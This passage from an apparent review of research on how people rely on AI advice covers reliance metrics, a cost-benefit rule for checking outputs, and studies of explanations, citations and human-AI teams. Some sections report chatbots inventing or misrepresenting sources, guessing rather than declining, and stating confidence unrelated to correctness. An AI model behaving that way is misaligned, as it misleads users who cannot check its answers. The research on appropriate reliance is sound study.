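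Guo and colleagues devised their method partly because the usual definition of appropriate reliance, relying on the AI when it is right and not when it is wrong, can lead to contradictions. For example, Ann scores below the AI alone, which suggests she should follow it more, but 17 of her 25 wrong answers match wrong advice, which suggests she should follow it less. According to Guo and colleagues, researchers have found the same contradiction in real experiments. They also object that the usual definition treats all errors alike, even though taking the AI's answer when it was about as likely to be right as one's own is a much smaller mistake than taking it when it was far less likely to be right.

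### Whether explanations help

In the hotel experiment, half the participants also saw an explanation of each verdict that highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI. Schemmer and colleagues analysed the answers of 199 people. Relative AI reliance was 30 per cent without explanations and 39 per cent with them. Relative self-reliance was 72 per cent without explanations and 69 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

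The two ratios together suggest that participants could not recognise wrong advice, although Schemmer and colleagues took the high relative self-reliance as a sign that they could. Without explanations, participants took about 30 per cent of the right advice and 28 per cent of the wrong advice, so they seem mostly to have kept their first answers whatever the AI said. With explanations they took 39 and 31 per cent, which is a little better. The task made it hard to do well, because people are barely better than chance at spotting these fake reviews and the researchers had chosen the reviews so that the AI, normally 86 per cent accurate, was right about only half of them. Neither group's final accuracy differed significantly from its accuracy without advice.

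Trust did not help participants tell right advice from wrong advice either. Those who reported more trust in the AI took more of both. The explanations had no measurable effect on trust.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a similar pattern. Explanations raised its combined measure of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave a single merged recommendation and by 3.8 points when it broke the advice into parts. But there was no evidence that explanations increased people's willingness to follow right advice more than their willingness to follow wrong advice. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them. The paper warns against interpreting the improvement as a better ability to tell right advice from wrong.

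### Three views of the same decisions

The 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, most of them from 2023 to 2025, use three different views of appropriate reliance. Ten use the traditional view, which is based only on the advice and the final answer. Another ten use the appropriateness view of Schemmer and colleagues, and two use the dominance view, which is based on whether the technology's influence on the person was beneficial or detrimental. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) had already presented the three sets of terms together. The table gives the names that Raees and Papangelis list for each possible case.

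| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
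| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

The dominance view calls taking good advice "beneficial over-reliance", which is confusing because taking good advice is not over-reliance in the ordinary sense.

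Two studies may both report over-reliance but divide by different totals. Ann gave up nine right answers for wrong advice. Schemmer and colleagues would divide by the 12 cases in which she could have made this mistake, which gives 75 per cent. The formula in Raees and Papangelis's appendix divides by all 44 disagreements, which gives 20 per cent. The traditional view also counts the eight cases where she and the AI were both wrong, so she over-relied on 17 of the AI's 20 wrong answers, or 85 per cent. A reader who compares over-reliance rates from different papers without checking the denominators may only be comparing these conventions.

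This may be one reason the review's results on interventions are so mixed. It counts seven studies with a positive effect on appropriate reliance, five with a negative effect and six with no clear effect. Second opinions tended to help, as did cognitive forcing, which makes people think for themselves before they accept the advice. Harder tasks and a poor first impression of the AI made reliance less appropriate. The review lists several common types of explanation, and displays of the AI's uncertainty, as having no effect.

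The judge-advisor design may act as a kind of cognitive forcing. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that answering before seeing the advice can reduce over-reliance, and that people may then stick to their first answer. The guesthouse owner who asks her assistant for a ferry time has no first answer to stick to, so experiments like these probably understate how readily she would accept a wrong time. Schemmer and colleagues suggest predicting people's first answers from those of others who worked without AI, but this would only approximate what a particular person would have said.

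The choice of participants also limits the results. Twenty of the 22 experiments used lay people or crowd workers, and almost half used a task unrelated to the participants' expertise. Seven used a simulated AI. Such experiments can show how people treat advice on subjects they know little about, but they are weak evidence about doctors or accountants, who have much more to check the advice against.

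### When the AI's errors follow a pattern

People may rely differently on two equally accurate AI systems. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) asked 46 lay people to decide from a list of symptoms whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. Each participant saw 60 patients with advice from one AI model and 60 with advice from another. The researchers had trained one model on equal numbers of cases of each disease and the other mostly on dengue cases, a fault known as class imbalance. They selected the patients so that each model gave 30 right and 30 wrong diagnoses.

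| | Balanced model | Unbalanced model |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.58 | 0.75 |

With the unbalanced model, participants kept more of their right answers but corrected hardly any of their wrong ones. Von Felten and colleagues think that some participants noticed the model's bias towards dengue and stopped following its advice, even when it was right.

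The instructions may also explain part of this difference. They described dengue as very rare, with only six locally acquired cases reported in Europe, but many of the patients shown with the unbalanced model had dengue. A participant who believed the instructions had good reason to doubt a diagnosis of dengue, even when it was right. If so, low relative AI reliance would partly reflect misleading information about the patients rather than a poor response to the AI.

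The experiment also shows a problem with using the first answer as a baseline. During the trials with the unbalanced model, participants became more likely to choose dengue even before they saw the advice, so their later first answers were no longer what they would have said without the AI. When a participant has learned the AI's error and makes it before seeing the advice, the two ratios leave the case out.

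### Experts with two advisers

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran two quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed nine teams and chose AI teammates from a pool of 16. In the bonus rounds, a team agreed on an answer, saw the answers of two AIs with their confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8 per cent of the time, and a randomly chosen AI was right 59.4 per cent of the time. The teams' final answers were right 81.7 per cent of the time, compared with 77.6 per cent for always choosing the better of the two AIs' answers.

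Gor and colleagues report an under-reliance rate of 3.9 per cent and an over-reliance rate of 1.7 per cent. Both are much lower than the rates for the hotel reviews, partly because many of the decisions were easy. The under-reliance rate covers 998 wrong first answers, and in 820 of these the team was unsure or had no answer. The team then had nothing to lose by accepting the AI's answer, and it failed to do so only 1.1 per cent of the time. When a team was confident in its wrong answer, the under-reliance rate was 16.9 per cent.

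The over-reliance rate covers 666 cases where the team's first answer was right, but in 604 of them at least one AI agreed with the team. In the other 62, where neither AI agreed, teams gave up their right answer 12.9 per cent of the time. This is the closest equivalent to the rate for the hotel reviews, where participants without explanations gave up about 28 per cent of their right answers when the AI was wrong. The quiz teams did better, but by much less than the over-reliance rate suggests.

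Teams accepted right advice much more readily when the two AIs agreed. Teams with a wrong first answer under-relied in 0.7 per cent of cases when the AIs agreed and in 6.2 per cent when they disagreed. Under-reliance was most common when one AI backed the team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one. In those cases, teams kept their wrong answer 64.5 per cent of the time. There were only 31 such cases, but they accounted for about half of the under-reliance in the tournaments. Gor and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. That may be too harsh, because a team that gets support from one of two outside sources has some reason to keep its answer.

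The effect of two AIs agreeing on a wrong answer is less clear. The paper's text reports over-reliance of more than 10 per cent in this situation, but its breakdown shows none in the 421 cases where the AIs agreed with each other and the team had been right. In at least 359 of those cases the AIs also agreed with the team, so there were few chances to observe over-reliance.

### When the first answer and the advice coincide

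Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance both leave out all cases where the first answer and the advice are both right or both wrong. For Ann and Ben, that is 56 of the 100 questions. Schemmer and colleagues, like von Felten and colleagues, exclude these cases because, if the answer is the same at every stage, no one can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on herself. Where there are more than two possible answers, a person and an AI who are both wrong at first can also reach the right one together. The quiz teams did this in 5.5 per cent of the cases where neither they nor the AIs had been right at first. Schemmer and colleagues treat such cases as collaboration rather than reliance.

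The exclusion is reasonable, but it leaves out one way advice can do harm. Suppose Ben is unsure about four of the eight questions on which he and the AI are both wrong. Without advice, he would have gone back to them and found his mistakes, but the AI agrees with him, so he moves on. He gets four fewer questions right because of the advice, yet his two ratios stay the same. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier research in which agreeing with an AI's conclusion made people examine its reasoning less closely. The quiz teams that kept a wrong answer because one AI supported it may have been doing something similar, and researchers could detect this only because a second AI disagreed.

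The blind spot grows when people and AI systems make the same mistakes. Ann and Ben's errors were independent of the AI's. If all 20 of the AI's errors had fallen among the 40 questions they got wrong, there would have been 20 shared errors instead of 8, and no questions that the person got right and the AI got wrong. Relative self-reliance would then be undefined, because its denominator would be zero. A researcher could find no over-reliance in such a study, even if the AI's agreement had stopped people from catching any of the 20 mistakes.

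The traditional view does count shared errors, but it counts all of them as over-reliance, including those that people would have made anyway. Confidence ratings can help show which shared errors the advice influenced. If someone becomes more confident in a wrong answer after the AI agrees with it, the advice has affected her even though her answer hasn't changed. Schemmer and colleagues collected ratings before and after each piece of advice, but they added up the changes over all 16 reviews, which mixes the shared errors with all the other cases.

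## When relying without checking is reasonable

A person scores lower on the two reliance ratios whenever she gives up a right answer for wrong advice. The ratios don't account for how likely the error was, how much harm it did or how long finding it would have taken her. In ordinary work people have to weigh all of these, because checking every output can take longer than doing the task without AI.

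### The checking rule

Suppose Irene, the guesthouse owner, has her assistant draft replies to booking requests. A wrong date or price takes her 100 minutes of phone calls and rearranging rooms to fix. Comparing a draft with her bookings calendar takes 3 minutes and reveals 80 per cent of the errors.

Let *q* be the chance that a draft contains an error, *d* the chance that a check finds it, *c* the cost of an error that gets through and *k* the cost of the check. If Irene sends the draft unchecked, she loses *qc* on average. If she checks it, she loses *k* for certain, plus *q*(1 − *d*)*c* for the errors she misses. Checking is the cheaper option when *k* + *q*(1 − *d*)*c* is less than *qc*, which simplifies to:

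chance of error × chance that the check finds it × cost of the error > cost of the check

For Irene, checking is worthwhile when the error rate is above 3 ÷ (0.8 × 100), or 3.75 per cent. If one draft in ten is wrong, each 3-minute check saves her 8 minutes on average. If one in fifty is wrong, it saves her only 1.6 minutes, so she is better off sending the drafts unchecked.

The threshold depends heavily on the stakes:

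| Cost of an error | Checking pays above an error rate of |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 37.5% |
| 100 minutes | 3.75% |
| 1,000 minutes | 0.375% |

If an assistant is wrong 2 per cent of the time, Irene should check its reply to a wedding party that wants every room for a week, but she needn't check its reply about a single night. She trusts the assistant equally in both cases because she expects the same error rate, but she should rely on it less for the wedding party.

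*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) gives a fuller version of the rule. In its model, a worker who finds an error has to redo the task and may get it wrong herself, so finding an error prevents, on average, only some of the trouble it would cause. The paper also shows that a worker and her employer can reasonably disagree about checking. Suppose Irene hires a receptionist who has to deal with only 20 of the 100 minutes of trouble an error causes. The receptionist's threshold for checking is an error rate of 18.75 per cent. If a tenth of the drafts are wrong, she has no reason of her own to check them, although each check would save the guesthouse 5 minutes overall. Warning her about the assistant's errors wouldn't help, because she already knows how common they are.

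People can also check more or less thoroughly. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) treats checking as a search that takes κ minutes on average to find an error if there is one. The chance that the search has still missed the error after *V* minutes is e^(−*V*/κ). Checking is worthwhile if the error rate is above κ ÷ (*c* − *R*), where *R* is the time needed to repair an error. In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, *c* is 600 and *R* is 10, so the threshold is about 0.85 per cent. Above it, the person should keep checking until the chance that an error is present and still unfound has fallen to 0.85 per cent. That takes about 12 minutes when a tenth of drafts are wrong and less than a minute when a hundredth are. In both cases, about 0.85 per cent of all drafts go out with an error. Until the AI's error rate falls below the threshold, a better AI therefore saves the person time but doesn't make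 her work more accurate.

Making checks easier reduces the errors that get through. Vasconcelos et al. (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, propose that over-reliance is often a strategic choice, in which people weigh the benefits of engaging with a task against the effort. Many explanations may have failed to reduce over-reliance because reading them was no easier than doing the task.

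### Cues that pick out the risky cases

Suppose 3 per cent of Irene's drafts are wrong. That is below her threshold, so if she has to treat them all alike, she should check none. But a fifth of the requests mention several dates, and the assistant gets 11 per cent of those wrong, compared with 1 per cent of the rest. The table gives her average losses over 100 drafts.

| Habit | Minutes spent checking | Minutes lost to errors | Total |
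|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| Check everything | 300 | 60 | 360 |
| Check only requests with several dates | 60 | 124 | 184 |

The cue reduces her cost by more than a third, even though the assistant itself has not improved. *The Checking Problem*, a 2026 paper on regulated firms, similarly recommends that AI buyers ask vendors whether the system signals when it is likely to be wrong and whether people can trace its citations, since these determine how much work a reviewer has.

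Citations can help people decide which answers to check. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered 16 questions each, first alone and then with help from CORA, an AI system that cites medical sources. When most of the physicians who rated a question thought that at least one citation supported CORA's answer, the answer was right 92.9 per cent of the time, compared with 65.8 per cent otherwise. With Irene's check, if an error wastes 20 minutes, only the unsupported answers would be worth checking. If an error wastes 100 minutes, both kinds would be.

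To use this cue, someone has to read the source and judge whether it supports the answer, and a wrong answer can still come with a convincing citation. When physicians were right at first and CORA was wrong, they gave up their answer in 2 of 25 cases where no citation seemed to support CORA, and in 15 of 23 where one did. Chanda and colleagues rightly call this a safety risk. But among all the disagreements in which a citation seemed to support CORA and exactly one side was right, CORA was right in 121 of 144. Following it in these cases was a good bet, even though it sometimes led physicians to give up a correct answer.

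### Making mistakes without over-trusting

Guo and colleagues' framework, which separated Ann's trouble in spotting errors from Ben's reluctance to follow the AI, compares the score for a person's decisions, *B*, with the scores of two ideal decision-makers. The first is free to choose the likelier answer every time, and its score is the rational benchmark, *R*. The second must follow the AI as often as the person does, and its score is *R*ₘ. The rational baseline, *R*₀, is the score from always following the AI or always following the person, whichever is better on average.

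The difference *R* − *R*₀ is the most that combining the person and the AI could add. Guo and colleagues use it as the unit for both losses:

loss from relying too much or too little = (*R* − *R*ₘ) ÷ (*R* − *R*₀)

loss from poor discrimination = (*R*ₘ − *B*) ÷ (*R* − *R*₀)

For Ann, *R*₀ is 80, *R* is 92, *R*ₘ is 91 and *B* is 75, so her losses are 0.08 and 1.33. They add up to more than 1 because she did worse than the AI alone.

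Even the ideal decision-maker gets some answers wrong, because she knows only what the person could have known at the time. Suppose an AI is right 97 per cent of the time, its user is right less often, and nothing distinguishes the AI's wrong answers from its right ones. The ideal decision-maker then does best by following the AI every time. She will make three mistakes in a hundred, but both her losses will be zero.

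A mistake with AI is due to over-trust when the person expected fewer errors of that kind than the system makes, and would have acted differently had she known the true rate. Mistakes can also have other causes. Irene, who correctly expects a 2 per cent error rate and skips the check, is just unlucky when a wrong date gets through. The receptionist also expects the right number of errors, but has little reason to prevent them. A person who overlooks a cue may be right about the AI's overall accuracy and rely on it about as often as she should, but in the wrong cases, which can mean she over-trusts it in the risky ones.

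Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law school admission test questions with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. Participants followed the AI slightly too often, but this barely reduced their performance. Almost all the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so a general warning to trust it less would have helped very little. The main analysis assumes an ideal decision-maker who could recognise every error, so it may exaggerate how poorly people distinguished good advice from bad, but a more cautious version that groups similar cases led to the same conclusion.

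Another reanalysis covered an experiment on predicting whether defendants would be arrested again. People who answered before seeing the AI's prediction came closer to relying on it the ideal amount, but they were slightly worse at telling when to follow it.

### Experiments that leave the decision underspecified

Taking an umbrella when the forecast gives a 70 per cent chance of rain isn't a bad decision, even if it doesn't rain. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025), in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, argue that many experiments on AI advice wrongly judge people by outcomes they could not have predicted. Researchers should call a choice wrong only if they gave participants enough information to work out the best choice, at least in principle. Participants must know the possible outcomes, the actions open to them and how the researchers will score each result,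 and they must be able to estimate how likely each outcome is.

Hullman and colleagues imagine a study in which people decide whether to book flights with the help of an AI that predicts delays. The researchers running it tell participants that the AI is 80 per cent accurate and show them a vaguely described confidence score, but don't tell them how often flights are late. Participants who also see explanations follow more of the AI's wrong predictions, and the researchers conclude that explanations promote over-reliance. But no participant could have worked out the chance of a delay, so there is no correct level of reliance to compare theirs with. The researchers can conclude that explanations changed people's behaviour, but not that the behaviour was irrational.

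Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. Of these, 39 used tasks with a scorable answer, and all of them drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only ten of the 39 gave participants enough information to find the best decision in at least one condition, and seven did so in every condition.

At least 14 of the 39 studies paid every participant the same amount regardless of performance. Errors didn't reduce their pay, so by the checking rule, checking was never worth their time. Some surely tried to be accurate anyway, but if others accepted wrong advice without reading it, that doesn't show that they over-trusted the AI.

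Hullman and colleagues use the ideal decision-maker as a standard for measuring behaviour and don't expect real people to calculate like one. The standard requires answers that researchers can score, so they can't apply it directly to decisions without known options and outcomes.

### Whether people and AI do better together

If people could tell an AI's good answers from its bad ones, a person and an AI together should outperform either alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested this with 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI outperformed people alone by a Hedges' *g* of 0.64 (roughly 0.64 standard deviations), but fell 0.23 short of whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

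The combination of people and AI beat both by 0.46 when people were better than the AI to begin with, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to follow advice on it. In one set of experiments, people judged 55 per cent of hotel reviews correctly, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together only 69 per cent. With photographs of birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent.

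Most of those systems were much simpler than today's language models, but generative AI has not changed the overall pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse, by 0.35, than the better of the person alone and the AI alone. Results varied widely, and combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so its results are probably weak evidence about the newest models.

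In medicine too, AI alone has sometimes done better than physicians using it. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with a language model scored 76 per cent and those without it scored 74 per cent, while the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that in a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI improved physicians' diagnoses, but physicians with AI did not reliably beat the AI alone. In *RareLens* (2026), a system for rare diseases handled 21.3 per cent of cases successfully from start to finish, compared with 10.0 per cent for physicians using it and 0.8 per cent for physicians without it.

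In the dermatology experiment, the physicians would have done better by copying CORA's answer every time. CORA raised their accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent, but the counts that Chanda and colleagues report imply that CORA's own answer was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5 per cent.

But people working with AI sometimes do better than the AI alone. The quiz teams in Gor and colleagues' study outperformed the better of their two AI advisers. In an experiment on managing stock, *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) found that people working with a language model did about 10 per cent better than the stronger of the two alone.

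*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed 667 people who answered questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People working alone were right 55.5 per cent of the time and GPT-4o alone was right 71 per cent of the time, but people who could talk with GPT-4o did better than either. They improved even on questions that GPT-4o could not solve by itself. Riedl and Weidmann also applied their method to the experiments of Bansal and colleagues, in which people received fixed advice and could not reply. In those experiments, people with AI did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong.

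The difference may arise because a person in a conversation can supply a missing fact or ask the AI to reconsider a step. But the tasks and people also differed, so the comparison doesn't prove that conversation caused it. GPT-4o is also an old model, and a person would have little to add to a model that already answers nearly all such questions correctly.

### When the AI is better than its user

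Suppose an AI is right 98 per cent of the time and its user 60 per cent, and their errors are independent. Only the AI is right on 39.2 per cent of questions, and only the user on 1.2 per cent. Even if she always chose the right answer when they disagreed, she would raise the score only from 98 to 99.2 per cent. To override the AI sensibly, she needs a warning sign that appears at least 33 times as often when only she is right as when only the AI is, and a vague feeling that something is off is unlikely to be that reliable.

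The physicians in the dermatology experiment faced a milder version of this problem. When they disagreed with CORA and saw no citation that supported it, they mostly kept their own answers. Exactly one side was right in 75 of these disagreements, and in 50 of those it was CORA. Missing support was a real warning sign, but it was too weak to justify preferring their own judgement.

When the gap is this wide, an experiment can hardly show people and AI doing better together. Guo and colleagues found this in Lai and Tan's earlier experiment on hotel reviews, where even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from people's own answers. How much the person's errors overlap with the AI's also matters. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models when a person with AI, a person alone or the AI alone does best, and finds that this depends on the AI's ability and on how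 much of its information the person already has. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that an AI second opinion in medicine adds safety only if the AI doesn't fail on the same cases as the clinician.

Checking can still be worthwhile for someone who is much worse at a task than the AI, because a check doesn't have to rely on her own opinion. Irene may be worse than her assistant at writing to guests in German, but her calendar still shows whether a room is free. The tenant didn't need to be better at law than the chatbot to check its answer against the lease in her drawer. For such users, appropriate reliance depends mostly on knowing which outputs to compare with an independent source and giving the AI information it can't get otherwise, and much less on their own second guess.

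Some organisations could divide the cases between people and AI instead. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that the best policy was to let the AI decide when it was confident and give people the uncertain cases, along with its prediction. Showing people the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the cases. People relied too little on the AI's predictions, mainly because they overestimated their own judgement rather than because they trusted the AI too little, so praising the AI would not address the main cause.

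A better AI can also lead people to put in too little effort. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a high-quality AI read applications less carefully, and performed worse, than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. It is sensible to check a more accurate system less, but these recruiters lost more by reducing their effort than they gained from the AI's extra accuracy.

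### Judging a habit instead of each act

People don't work out probabilities before sending an email, and most don't know their assistant's error rate, so the checking rule would be useless if it required a calculation for every draft. People can instead use it to assess a habit, such as checking every reply that mentions several dates. Irene can follow that habit without arithmetic, and the rule shows whether it leaves her better off over a year than checking everything or nothing.

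A rough habit is usually good enough, because wrongly checking or not checking wastes little time when the error rate is near the threshold. If 5 per cent of Irene's drafts are wrong, she ought to check them, but she loses only 1 minute per draft on average if she doesn't. If 20 per cent are wrong, she loses 13 minutes. An unnecessary check never wastes more than 3 minutes. Lijo finds a similar imbalance. In the example with a 600-minute error, someone who thinks the AI errs a tenth as often as it really does can lose 33.5 minutes per task on average, while someone who thinks it errs ten times too often loses about 7. People who are unsure of the error rate should therefore check more when an error would lose them much more time than a check takes.

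Judging people by their habits is also fairer to those who miss something. Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes Moray and Inagaki's objection that calling behaviour complacent blames an operator for failing to detect a signal. An operator with several instruments to watch can divide her attention perfectly and still be looking elsewhere when one fails. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* avoids this problem by assessing an operator's whole pattern of monitoring in a flight simulation. By this measure, an operator is complacent if she looks less often than she should, whether or not she misses a failure.

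Irene still has to learn roughly how often her assistant is wrong. If her check found every error, she could conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate was below 3.75 per cent after 79 correct drafts in a row. Her check finds only 80 per cent of errors, so she needs 99 drafts in a row with no error found, which takes about five hours. Lijo's stricter threshold of 0.85 per cent requires 352 correct drafts. Early checks are therefore more useful than the rule implies, because they help her estimate the error rate as well as catch errors. She also has reason to repeat some of them when the company changes the model.

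A single mistake gives a user little reason to abandon her habit of relying on drafts without checking them. If she believes that 2 per cent of drafts are wrong, she should expect a wrong date to get through now and then. Four wrong drafts out of 20 are a stronger reason to abandon it, because at that error rate fewer than one in a thousand batches of 20 would contain that many.

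## Judging a chatbot's answers to factual questions

Irene can learn how often her assistant's drafts are wrong by comparing them with her calendar. People who ask a chatbot a factual question often have nothing to check the answer against, or don't check, and judge it by its text. They may believe it because it is fluent or long, sounds confident or friendly, or cites sources.

A feature such as a citation is a useful sign that an answer is right only if it appears in a larger share of right answers than of wrong ones. Suppose a chatbot is right 90 per cent of the time and cites a source in 80 per cent of its right answers. If it also cites one in 80 per cent of its wrong answers, an answer with a citation is still 90 per cent likely to be right. If it cites one in only 40 per cent of its wrong answers, answers with a citation are right about 95 per cent of the time and answers without one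 75 per cent of the time.

### Signs of a right answer

People can be very poor at telling right answers from wrong ones by reading them. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 American users of generative AI a screenshot of a chatbot answering one question, about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a pushed block or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some participants saw a right answer and others a wrong one. The wrong answer about the plant recommended watering it every day, the one about the block multiplied two numbers instead of dividing them, and the one about the drug gave doses several times too high. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the accuracy of the right answers at 3.78 on average and that of the wrong ones at 3.63.

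The wrong answers were as fluent and neatly laid out as the right ones. Fluency is a fair sign of knowledge in people, who tend to hesitate over subjects they don't know, but language models write fluently about almost everything.

*What large language models know and what people think they know* found that longer explanations made users more confident in an answer even when the extra length did not make it more accurate. A confident tone may be some evidence that an answer is right, but weaker evidence than people might expect. According to *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), the confidence a model reports depends more on how firmly it has settled on an answer than on whether the answer is right.

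Citations are a better sign that an answer is correct, if someone reads them. In Chanda and colleagues' dermatology experiment, answers that physicians thought had a supporting citation were right much more often than the rest. A citation alone is weaker evidence, because chatbots can misrepresent or invent sources. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research in which citations increased trust even when they gave the answer little support.

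A contradiction within an answer is a strong warning, since the two statements can't both be true. People do notice contradictions. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* found in an experiment with 308 participants that they relied less on wrong answers whose explanations were inconsistent. But many wrong answers are consistent, so the absence of a contradiction is only slightly reassuring.

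### False claims in a friendly tone

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested whether a chatbot's conversational style makes people believe false information. They told 477 participants they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent it one prompt from a list and received a false answer, in either a more or a less conversational style. One example was the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer (McVerry 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*).

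Participants found the false information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational. Sundar suggests that a conversational answer seems tailored to the person's question. The conversational style also weakened the negative machine heuristic, a tendency to assume that machines lack human intuition and judgement.

Participants rated how credible the chatbot was but did not have to act on its claims, so the experiment measured only their trust. A higher rating did not necessarily mean acceptance, since people could find the friendly chatbot's claim about ginger more credible than the plain one's and still reject both. The friendly tone was unrelated to accuracy here, so it was no reason to find a claim more credible. Flattery and agreement can also win trust without improving an answer, but they matter more in personal advice.

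### Cognitive surrender

The most detailed evidence on how often people accept wrong answers comes from three experiments at the Wharton School. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave participants seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10p, but it costs 5p.

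In the first experiment, 121 participants worked alone and 238 could consult an assistant based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it randomly give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short justification. Participants consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7 per cent of its right answers and 79.8 per cent of its wrong ones.

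The second experiment had 485 participants, some of whom got only 30 seconds per puzzle. The third had 450, some of whom earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they were right. The table shows how often participants followed the assistant after consulting it. The last column is a simple measure of how well they could tell its right answers from its wrong ones, because someone who couldn't would follow both equally often.

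| Experiment and condition | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% | 12.9 |
| 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 5.7 |
| 2, 30 seconds per puzzle | 67.4% | 72.3% | −4.9 |
| 3, no reward or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 |
| 3, reward and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 |

Shaw and Nave call it cognitive surrender when people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning for themselves. They distinguish this from cognitive offloading, in which someone hands over a particular step, as with a calculator, but keeps thinking.

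The figure of 79.8 per cent overstates the harm, because the assistant's wrong answers were ones people are inclined to give anyway. Participants who worked alone got 45.8 per cent of the puzzles right. When the assistant was set to give a wrong answer, accuracy fell to 31.5 per cent, although participants consulted it on only 52.8 per cent of those puzzles. If the people who consulted it were otherwise as good at the puzzles as everyone else, consulting it led to about 27 fewer right answers per 100 consultations.

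Following the assistant may also have been reasonable. Nobody told participants that it would often be wrong, and someone used to getting good answers from ChatGPT might sensibly expect it to solve a short puzzle. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be the best choice. The participants' confidence is harder to defend. Those with the assistant rated their confidence nearly 12 points higher on average than those without it (77.0 per cent against 65.3 per cent), but were only about 5 points more accurate.

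In Shaw and Nave's study, participants who reported more trust in AI were more likely to follow the assistant's wrong answers. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman found the opposite in 1993, that people more inclined to trust automation noticed more of its failures. But Shaw and Nave's participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, so their reported trust may partly reflect how well they thought the assistant had done.

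Answers to the puzzles are also easier to check than answers to factual questions. A person can test the answer of 10p with a little arithmetic, because the bat alone would then cost £1.10. They can't check a drug dose from the text of the answer alone, so people might accept wrong facts even more readily unless they look them up.

### How often the model guesses

People should trust some models' answers much less than others', even when the answers look alike. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures a model's hallucination rate: of the questions the model doesn't answer correctly, the share it answers wrongly instead of declining. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reported a rate of 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reported 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11 per cent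 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon. These differences are large, though small ones would mean little because the models did not all run at the same effort setting.

A rate of 59 per cent does not mean that 59 per cent of a model's answers are wrong. The rate leaves out every question that the model gets right. If a model can answer a proportion *a* of the questions correctly and guesses wrongly on a proportion *g* of the rest, then:

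share of its answers that are wrong = (1 − *a*)*g* ÷ (*a* + (1 − *a*)*g*)

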